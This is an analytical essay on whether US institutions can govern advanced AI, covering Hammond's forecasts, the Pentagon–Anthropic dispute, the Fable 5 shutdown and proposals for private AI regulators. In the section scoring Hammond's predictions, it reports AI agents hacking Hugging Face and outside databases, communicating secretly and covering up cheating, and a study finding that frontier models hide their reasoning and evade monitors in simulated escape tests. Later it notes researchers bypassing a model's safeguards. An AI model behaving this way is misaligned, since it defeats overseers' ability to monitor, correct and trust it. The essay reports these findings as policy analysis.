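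Estimates of AI adoption among private firms depend heavily on how surveys define use. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Yet Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*, a summary of Stanford's latest AI Index, gives an adoption rate of 88%. A rate that high is easy to reach if a single use anywhere in a large organisation counts.

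Differences in size distort the 2023 figures, which put British public bodies ten times ahead of American firms in AI use. Most firms are tiny, whereas a ministry has thousands of employees, at least one of whom has probably found a use for AI. A fair test would compare organisations of similar size doing similar work, such as a public and a private insurer, and measure how long each takes to settle a claim.

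These figures therefore do not show that the private sector is moving much faster overall. They do not show that government is keeping up either, because an official can use a chatbot every day while the agency's procedures stay the same. The tax department whose fraud detector found fake companies had adopted AI by any of these measures, but still failed to follow up on time.

### Hammond's scenario so far

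Hammond's third *AI and Leviathan* essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation republished in September 2023, makes predictions for five periods, assuming the American government barely reforms. The first period still has a year to run, so most of the predictions are not yet due.

| Period | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–27 | AI agents get loose and infect computers across the internet | Partly right |
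| | Countries rush to nationalise computing power | Has not happened |
| | AI brings a wave of downsizing like that of the late 1990s | No large effect on total employment |
| 2028–31 | The White House and Congress regulate frontier developers, whose models must pass safety tests | Partly here early, through state laws and voluntary federal testing |
| | Open models fall further behind private ones | The gap has narrowed |
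| | The largest models prove easy to control | Looks wrong |
| 2032–35 | AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts | Filings rose early, but federal courts had not slowed by the end of 2025 |
| | Tax revenue declines | Federal revenue reached a record in fiscal 2026 |
| | Most cars on the road drive themselves | Not yet |
| 2036–39 | Manufacturers build general-purpose robots at scale | Not yet; robots fail at most household tasks |
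| | The government outsources its largest technical projects | Partly here early |
| 2040 on | Many cities turn themselves into company towns | Not yet |
| | Engineers finish training a superintelligence, around 2045 | Some forecasters expect this much sooner |

Some of the changes Hammond predicted came early, but they support his view of the direction of change more than his account of how institutions fail. Lawsuits by people without lawyers began to surge about eight years before he expected the courts to be in crisis, but the surge is not yet a crisis. Governments also began to oversee frontier models (the most capable ones) sooner than he predicted. He expected the White House and Congress to do this, but California acted first, and the federal framework that followed in June 2026 is voluntary.

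Hammond's prediction about loose agents is harder to score because only part of it has come true. He was right that agents would break into other people's systems, but they have not yet caused the epidemic he imagined, which would resemble the Morris worm, a program that spread by itself and disabled much of the early internet in 1988. In 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says the agents communicated secretly through message boards, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which agents did things nobody had asked for. By November, legal scholars at a forum were debating how the government should respond (Harvard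 Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026).

The prediction of nationalised computing has been the most clearly wrong so far. The American government has instead formed partnerships with technology companies. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Energy Department's plans for nine supercomputers at three national laboratories, paid for with public and private money. One of them, designed with Oracle, will contain 100,000 Nvidia chips. This fits Hammond's later prediction that the state will depend on companies for projects it once ran itself, although the machines will sit in public laboratories.

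Hammond also expected alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, to become easier as models grew. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, suggests the opposite. It found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models were more likely than earlier models to evade a monitor that saw only their actions.

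A model that is hard to monitor may still do what people want, so the report does not prove that alignment itself is getting harder. But Hammond predicted that the biggest models would be "eminently controllable", and people cannot be confident of controlling what they cannot monitor. The Breakthrough Journal essay sees little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition. Even if that is right, the agents still violated their instructions.

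Hammond's most important mistake may be the order of events. His essay ends with engineers about to switch on a superintelligence in a country whose institutions have already decayed too far to stop them. If superintelligence arrives in the next few years, the courts, Congress and the agencies will still be largely intact. They would have a better chance of controlling it than the institutions in his story, but much less time to prepare.

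### How much time institutions may have

Some forecasts would leave states very little time to adapt. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They meant an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

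Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, which measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

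METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3 times, with the same 80% share, AI would add only about a quarter to the historical pace.

The group has also changed its mind repeatedly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the time of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median date for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change, three months before the sharp revision. A public agency could not sensibly rewrite its plans every time these dates moved.

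But forecasts of slower progress have recently been less accurate. Todd compared predictions with about 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

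But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Capabilities advanced faster than predicted without changing the economy much, as Narayanan and Kapoor's theory implies. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take "decades, not months or years".

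The two sides disagree most about what happens when AI begins improving itself. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence could remove many obstacles to its own adoption, for example by helping persuade officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of the important limits, such as regulation and the cost of experiments on people, lie outside the AI, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They acknowledge, though, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself in this way.

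METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up research at one company, but human researchers are still involved. An August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, an index of Narayanan and Kapoor's work, reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

The AI Futures Project's forecast gives public institutions little time to adapt. Even under Narayanan's forecast, they may not have long to deal with overload, because litigants and lobbyists can use each new model as soon as it is released. If AI surpasses top experts before 2028, the Congress elected in November 2026 will still be in office, and most federal judges will be the ones serving now.

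## Companies, the presidency or a rebuilt state

If the courts, Congress and the agencies cannot adapt in time, others may take over the power they lose. On Hammond's default path, most of it passes to private companies, but in 2026 the president was its most visible user. Hammond and Ball would both prefer that Americans rebuild their government.

### Private cities

Hammond uses the airport as his model for techno-feudalism in the third *AI and Leviathan* essay, on the Foundation for American Innovation's website. Contractors do most of the work at airports and the food is overpriced, but travellers accept this, and Hammond thinks private airports tend to be nicer than public ones. He argues that reputation and contracts keep private companies honest, even though constitutional rights constrain them less than they constrain a government. He also argues that companies can turn people away.

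He expects many cities to reorganise themselves as companies after 2040. Checkpoints would scan arriving cars for contraband and log their passengers, and sensors would check the sewage for engineered pathogens. The federal government would become a "glorified nexus of competitive contracts", and the army would deal mainly with domestic threats.

A company town could pay for security out of rents. Suppose a company owns 100,000 homes, and safer streets would make each one worth another $500 a year to its tenants. The company could then raise rents by $50 million a year, so it would profit from any security programme that costs less than that. Tenants could not free ride as the factory's neighbours could, because nobody can live in the town without paying rent.

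Hammond answers worries about rights by pointing out that people can leave. But if moving costs a family $10,000, the company can overcharge them by nearly that much, or treat them equally badly in other ways, before they go. People whom no city will admit are even worse off, because in Hammond's scenario few people go outside the city limits without private security.

American law also limits what company towns may do. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court ruled that a company that owned a whole town could not stop a Jehovah's Witness from handing out religious literature there. A private city could ignore rulings like this only if the courts had already lost the power to enforce them.

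### AI companies' wealth and the state's reliance on them

Hammond predicted that a handful of companies would pass trillion-dollar valuations around 2030. Apple had already done so in 2018, so such valuations are weak evidence of whether companies are replacing states. By September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $2 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*.

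Even at that price, the whole company would be worth less than five months of federal revenue. The valuation also reflects profits that investors expect, which depend on courts enforcing the company's contracts and governments letting it sell its models.

The U.S. government relies on Anthropic too. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, Anthropic agreed to supply all three branches of government.

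But the government could drop Anthropic fairly quickly. When President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Claude in February 2026, the Treasury removed it within about a week, while the Pentagon allowed itself six months. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. A government with several suppliers can threaten any one of them, even if it could not manage if it lost them all.

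### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without human control, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

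Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns understandable and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

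Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump used social media to announce the government-wide ban and threaten "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred the military's contractors from all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in early March.

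The Pentagon argues that a private company should not decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and accused it of seeking an "approval role". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call them for permission to make an exception to the restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also alarmed the Pentagon by questioning the use of Claude in one operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

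Anthropic replied that it had never objected to any particular military operation, and Amodei confirmed that it did not object to the one its executive had asked about. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

### Two rulings on two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The only rationale in the government's record was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

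On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever Anthropic's motive.

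MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building safety limits into its product.

The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has. Lin found that the company cannot see the military's prompts, that it cannot change or shut down a model after delivery, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The Washington court thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic evidently cannot switch Claude off during a battle, but it influences what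 the next version will refuse. Testing can reduce the risk from such refusals, but it cannot cover every situation a soldier might face.

Each side has therefore won something. Lin's permanent injunction stands, but defence contractors must still follow the restrictions the Washington court upheld (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

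### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that asked agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

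The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives both sides' accounts. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform prohibited cybersecurity tasks. A White House official said that officials had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. Anthropic said that other available models could perform the same tasks and that cyber defenders routinely did such work. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

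Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the Commerce Department issued its order in an unpublished letter, and that nothing about the episode appeared in the official register of federal rules. At the G7 summit in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had warned that American companies would suffer if their government could switch off their products overnight.

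### Licensing by request

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that companies cannot regard a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use the same power to favour allies or demand political changes to a model's answers. In *The Many Open Questions*,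 an October 2026 article for Lawfare, he adds that the public still does not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it.

Hammond's own think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, published a similar criticism from the right. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knows how to qualify for approval. According to thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Ball wanted Congress to pass a federal law on frontier models that would override state laws, and thought the planned order was probably worse than nothing.

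The government has a reasonable case for reviewing models that could help hackers, but the new framework remains secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the case for review but points out that export rules have long combined published thresholds with classified tests. Companies could therefore tell whether a rule applied to them without learning how the government would test their product.

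Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing scheme with no basis in statute. But a company has to sue first, and OpenAI complied instead. Companies that hope for government contracts, or for quick approval of their next model, have good reason to do the same.

### A failing republic or a powerful state

Ball published *Clawed* in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, three days after Trump's order. Gizmodo quotes his description of the dispute as a "death rattle of the old republic", whose machinery seemed too damaged to last. On this reading, a government that cannot pass laws about AI resorts to threatening companies one at a time. A Hoover Institution interview with Ball (2026) covers the erosion of constitutional norms and the fear that powerful AI will arrive when the republic is least able to govern it. Ball and Hammond's think tank later supported Anthropic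 in the Washington case, according to the list of briefs in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The same events can support the conclusion that the state is not obsolete, since the government made a company withdraw its best models in an evening and persuaded a rival to delay a launch just by asking. Anthropic asked the Washington court in March to suspend the designation. The judges refused in April, after weighing a "relatively contained" financial loss for one company against the military's need to choose its own suppliers in wartime.

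Both readings can be right, because Ball is describing the republic, meaning government through settled law, while the objection concerns the power of the state. The sociologist Michael Mann drew a related distinction in 1984 between despotic power, which lets rulers act without negotiating with society, and infrastructural power, which lets them carry out decisions throughout a country. The June order needed little infrastructural power, because a few officials could send a letter to one company, which then carried out the order. Deciding which models are safe enough to release is much harder, and if the think tank is right, the administration did not know what standard to apply.

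The courts' response only partly fits Ball's account. The California ruling shows that judges could still declare presidential retaliation unlawful, though the final judgment came six months after the ban. The Washington court held that Congress had given the Pentagon the power it used, which would make some of the coercion lawful. The June shutdown ended in a private agreement, which left its legality unsettled.

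These events count against Hammond's default path, at least for now. The richest AI developers cannot ignore the federal government, and one of them changed how it releases models to get its product back. But the president gained this influence without Congress debating it or agencies writing public rules, so the old regulatory state did not share in the gain.

### Rebuilding the government

Hammond prefers a future open society with AI-assisted public services on the Estonian model. Estonians use a digital identity to sign documents and deal with nearly every public office online. Agencies keep separate databases but can request records from one another through a common system, which has been running since 2001. The law discourages them from asking people for the same information twice. Citizens can check many of their records to see who has looked at them. The state is capable but there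 is some protection against misuse, which is roughly what Hammond means by a constrained Leviathan.

The United States would find Estonia's digital government hard to copy. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and rebuilt its government after leaving the Soviet Union in 1991, with few old computer systems to replace. The United States has 50 state governments, no national identity card and decades of incompatible records. Individual agencies could still adopt parts of the model, such as sharing tax records so that people don't have to enter the same information again on a benefits form.

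Before any of this, Hammond wants to reform the civil service, procurement and the structure of agencies. The Pentagon's security agency, for example, took 18 months to vet Anthropic before the company could support classified projects, long enough for developers to replace their leading models. Besides faster purchasing, agencies need staff who can judge what they are buying and the authority to change their procedures around it.

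Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to organise an agency around AGI. In one, a single system does all the work by making copies of itself that share information. In the other, many AI agents take over the separate jobs of a traditional bureaucracy, with its fixed powers, written records and chains of command. A single system might be faster, but whoever controls it controls the whole agency. Separate agents would make it easier to limit what each can do and to trace who authorised a decision, provided that different people controlled them.

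To limit these dangers, the paper recommends technical safeguards, privacy-enhancing technology, meaningful human oversight and rules that adapt as AI changes. It also proposes new forms of public participation, such as personal AI models that could represent people's views in consultations or even votes. The paper acknowledges that AI officials would be hard to hold accountable, since nobody can punish an AI system as they would a person.

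Human officials are not always much of a check either. After Trump's post in February, agencies dropped Claude within days, and State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Oversight is more likely to work if the law gives officials, inspectors or judges the right to refuse an order and protects them when they do.

The American government can evidently move fast when the president gives a simple order, but rebuilding an agency takes money from Congress, new staff and years of consistent direction. The 2025 agreement to supply Claude to all three branches lasted about six months before Trump ended most of it with a social media post. A reformed agency that depended on one company's AI could lose it just as suddenly, so rebuilding probably requires several suppliers and systems that can switch between them.

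### The case for keeping markets and democracy

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein take a more conservative view than Hammond or Ball. According to Forethought's introduction to an interview with them, they start from the assumption that free markets and democratic government may already provide most of the answers for a world with advanced AI. They then examine the usual arguments for these institutions and conclude that most would still hold and several would become stronger.

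They think AI weakens one family of arguments for democracy. If voting is valuable because it pools many people's knowledge, a very capable AI might do that better. But elections also give rulers a reason to serve the public. Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend and needs 100 supporters to stay in power. Paying each supporter $1 million works better than spending the money on a water system worth $30 to each of ten million people. If the ruler needs millions of votes instead, the same money comes to less than $20 a voter, so the water system wins more support. Smarter AI does not change this calculation as long as the ruler still needs the votes.

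Democracy can also make a government's promises more credible, because a ruler whom voters and courts can restrain will find it harder to seize a company after encouraging people to invest in it. The Anthropic dispute tests this argument. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company told the Washington court the ruling would expose American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the company had given the same court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Losses on that scale would give investors a reason to doubt the government's promises.

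Salib and Goldstein's view counts against replacing democracy with private cities, since a landlord who does not need residents' votes has less reason to serve those who cannot easily leave. It also counts against a president who governs by private agreement. They are wary of detailed designs for an ideal future and prefer to judge changes one at a time, which suggests repairing institutions rather than waiting to found new ones.

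But democracy might not survive even if it would still work better. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AGI could make autocracy more competitive by ending rulers' dependence on human supporters. In the example above, a ruler who needed neither the 100 supporters nor the ten million voters could keep the whole $100 million.

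## What the argument implies for regulation

People who expect AI to outpace existing institutions draw at least four conclusions about regulating it. Some think that regulation is futile. Others think that early rules would lock in the wrong institutions, that private regulators should replace public ones, or that the state should rebuild its own capacity first. Ball and Hammond between them hold versions of the last three views, and neither considers regulation futile.

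### Simple rules and old agencies

Regulators can enforce many rules without understanding the latest models, so regulation need not be futile. If a law makes large AI companies publish a safety plan by 1 January, an official with a list of companies can check on 2 January which ones have done so. Judging the plans' quality takes more expertise, but outsiders can do some of that once the plans are public. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic also showed that an old agency can stop a large company quickly.

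The claim that regulation is futile is more plausible for small models that anyone can copy. According to *Ninety-five theses on AI*, it is pointless in a free society to try to restrict capabilities that are already widely available or cheap to train. Ball made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that runs a podcast, about the possibility that someone builds an open model (one that people can download and run themselves) to help make a bioweapon. Ball thought the government could be sure of stopping this only by intruding massively into private life.

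He still thought the government should act, by combining several imperfect protections, including safeguards on AI models, checks on people who order synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks and rapid vaccine production. If each of three protections stopped half of the attempts that reached it, only one in eight would succeed. Some of these protections are also easier to enforce than a ban on models, because there are far fewer companies that make synthetic DNA than people who own computers.

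### Ball's reasons for waiting

In the September 2025 interview, soon after he left the White House, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more. He argues for waiting because nobody knows much about the form AI will take, not because he assumes it will stay weak.

His example was an AI that learns new skills on the job. Today's rules would mostly still fit if developers achieved this by letting a model process far more text at once. But if the model kept changing its own internal settings as it worked, it could pass a regulator's tests in January and behave quite differently by March.

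Ball also worries that rules outlast the circumstances that led to them. He fears that a few AI companies will become too powerful, and thinks open models might prevent this by spreading the technology. A law against rogue AI could restrict open models and so help create the concentration of power he fears. He admits that open models might turn out to be terrible, and sees this uncertainty as a reason not to settle the question by law yet.

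He thinks legislators often choose the wrong tools because they treat technical problems as legal ones. By his account, the European Union passed a 110-page law that told companies to do a good job with AI, and when companies asked officials what that meant, the officials asked them the same question.

Ball also worries about capture, in which interest groups gain influence over a regulator and use its powers for their own ends. For example, teachers who feared for their jobs might press an office set up to prevent AI-assisted pandemics to look into the risks of AI in classrooms. Ball cites laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental health services, and he regards these laws as protection for therapists. The laws also have a plausible safety purpose, since bad advice can harm vulnerable people. Ball accepts that society may want to protect some jobs, but he doesn't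 think an office created for catastrophic risks should do it.

He makes exceptions where both the threat and the remedy are clear. Powerful quantum computers would break today's encryption, so the American government set standards for new encryption before anyone had built such a computer.

### Slow to pass and slow to repeal

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that legislators who wait may act too late, and that early rules would let them learn from experience. His argument, like Ball's expectation that bad rules will last too long, assumes that institutions are slow to change.

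Suppose a rule would be worth $100 million a year if AI developed in one way and would cost $60 million a year if it developed in another. Both are equally likely, and legislators will know the answer in a year. Passing the rule now is worth $20 million on average over that year. If a bad rule then took five more years to repeal, it would cost another $300 million, or $150 million on average, so waiting would be better. But if legislators who waited then needed three years to pass a good rule, they would lose $300 million in benefits, or $150 million on average. With both delays, acting now is $20 million better on average, the same as with neither delay.

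Slow institutions are therefore a reason to prefer rules that are easy to undo, not a general reason to wait. Such rules include laws with an expiry date and duties to disclose information. Ball's argument applies most strongly to creating a new agency, which would have its own staff and political allies and be much harder to remove.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Ball has applied this reasoning to two California bills by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047, from 2024, would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards against critical harms, and created a state body to oversee them. Ball attacked the first draft under the title "California's effort to strangle AI". Amendments brought him closer to supporting the bill, but he remained moderately opposed. He thought the liability provisions were premature, disliked the use of training compute (the amount of computation used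 to train a model) to decide which models to cover, and was less sure than the bill's supporters about the nature of the risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

About a month after the final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model that reasoned at length before answering. Ball concluded that AI would soon be superhuman at coding and mathematics. In 2025 he supported SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Legislators had dropped a requirement for annual independent audits, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 still uses a compute threshold, which Ball expects to become less suitable over time.

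His change of mind fits his theory fairly well. The threat became clearer, and he backed a law based on disclosure, which he considers useful in almost any future. But he also defended the delay by saying no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is weak evidence, because even if the risk were 2% a year, most years would pass without a catastrophe.

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, is puzzled by writers who believe AI could cause disasters and support targeted rules in principle, yet oppose the targeted bills that legislators propose. Ball's support for SB 53 partly answers this criticism, although SB 53 requires less of companies than the bill he opposed.

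Two weeks after the interview, Ball wrote that his greatest fear was that resistance to change would "encase the institutions of the present in amber". He urged people who want faster AI and people who worry about its safety to work together on a federal law overriding problematic state rules. According to *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a reply to Ball from the International Center for Law & Economics, by May 2026 he was weighing hard-to-dismiss risks in hacking and biosecurity against a strong case for not regulating AI broadly in advance. The reply objects that this treats AI as a single thing to govern, although rules work very differently at different layers of the technology. Ball also wanted Congress to pass a law on frontier models, so he was no longer arguing simply for delay.

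### Hammond's middle position

In the first *AI and Leviathan* essay, on the Foundation for American Innovation's website, Hammond sees a "huge middle ground" between an "FDA for AI models" and releasing powerful models to everyone as soon as training ends. Within that middle ground, his theses support safety tests and disclosures for training runs that cost $100 million or more, with a compute threshold as a simple, temporary way to identify the developers. He considers most other AI regulation premature and would combine these rules with deregulation in most other sectors.

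Hammond and Ball agree on regulating a few large developers but disagree on how to identify them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules should cover large companies rather than particular models or uses. In the interview, Ball gave the example of companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on developing AGI. Companies already track their research spending to reduce their taxes, so they have little reason to understate it. If engineers learned to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, the model might fall below a fixed compute threshold, but a large developer would probably still exceed the spending threshold. A small company that built such a model cheaply could fall below both.

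Hammond also wants deep reform of the government itself. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Charlie Bullock (not Hammond's co-author Justin Bullock) make a related case for building government capacity early. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that its effects are profoundly uncertain, and that the government will have to oversee it somehow. They warn that a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable to start building capacity will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

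Because institutions take years to build, the argument implies that work on them should start early. But regulation can begin before that work is finished. An agency that receives safety reports from five companies has a reason to hire people who can understand them, and those people will learn from the reports what else the agency needs.

### How a private regulator would work

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI while both were at OpenAI. Under their plan, the government decides what result it wants, such as a limit on how often a model gives usable instructions for making a weapon. It licenses several private regulators, and each AI company has to buy the services of one. The private regulators choose their own methods and compete for customers. The government checks their results and can withdraw their licences.

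Ball said he was 65% to 70% happy with this idea. His own version borrows from bank supervision, where an examiner who finds something legal but worrying can send the bank a "matter requiring attention" and look again in six months. Private supervisors could do the same for AI developers, with help from AI, and the government would charter the supervisors and occasionally audit them. This would suit a slow government, because its officials would need to understand perhaps five supervisors rather than every new model.

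California has now passed a voluntary version, SB 813. Fathom, a non-profit that Ball has advised on the idea, sponsored the bill. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) differs a great deal from the version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

| | March 2025 version | Signed version, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private verifier | The state's Attorney General | The Government Operations Agency |
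| How the verifier stays independent | It audits its own independence | Companies may pay it at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result |
| What it checks | Whether developers take "heightened care" to prevent injury and damage | The risks of an AI system, and the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law |
| What protection a company receives | A defence against injury and damage claims, except for intentional misconduct | A court may consider the audit, but the audit does not decide the case |

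The Senate committee gave an example of what the original defence would have covered. If a company noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software but put its cars on the road anyway, and one killed a pedestrian, the family could not have won damages from the company or the software's developer. The bill's author first weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which victims could rebut with evidence. Later drafts dropped the presumption too (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

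Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, along with another that creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria for verifiers.

No company has to use a verifier. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), the Truth on the Market version of the reply to Ball, explains that companies opt in for a better reputation and sometimes for legal protection. California offers little legal protection, so few companies may join. But stronger protection would give those that joined less reason to prevent harm.

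Mandatory audits avoid this problem. Illinois's version of SB 53, for example, requires annual audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year.

### The laxest certifier

The Senate committee warned that verifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. Suppose a strict verifier fails 30% of models and a lax one fails 10%, and each failure costs the developer $50 million in delays. The developer's expected cost is $15 million with the strict verifier and $5 million with the lax one, so it would pay up to $10 million more for the lax one. California's rule on fees does not remove this incentive, because a developer that dislikes a result can hire a different verifier next time.

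A better remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. A 2013 study by Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

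Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for AI evaluators, which would apply part of this remedy. But someone would still have to run the fund and recheck the evaluators' work, and a safety evaluation is harder to repeat than a pollution reading. There are also few evaluators. Industry groups told California legislators that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent". Private regulators could reduce the government's workload, but they would need a competent public body to oversee them.

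### Slowing AI down instead

If institutions adapt too slowly to AI, legislators could try to slow its spread so that institutions fall less far behind. Ball and Hammond accept that institutions adapt too slowly but reject this conclusion.

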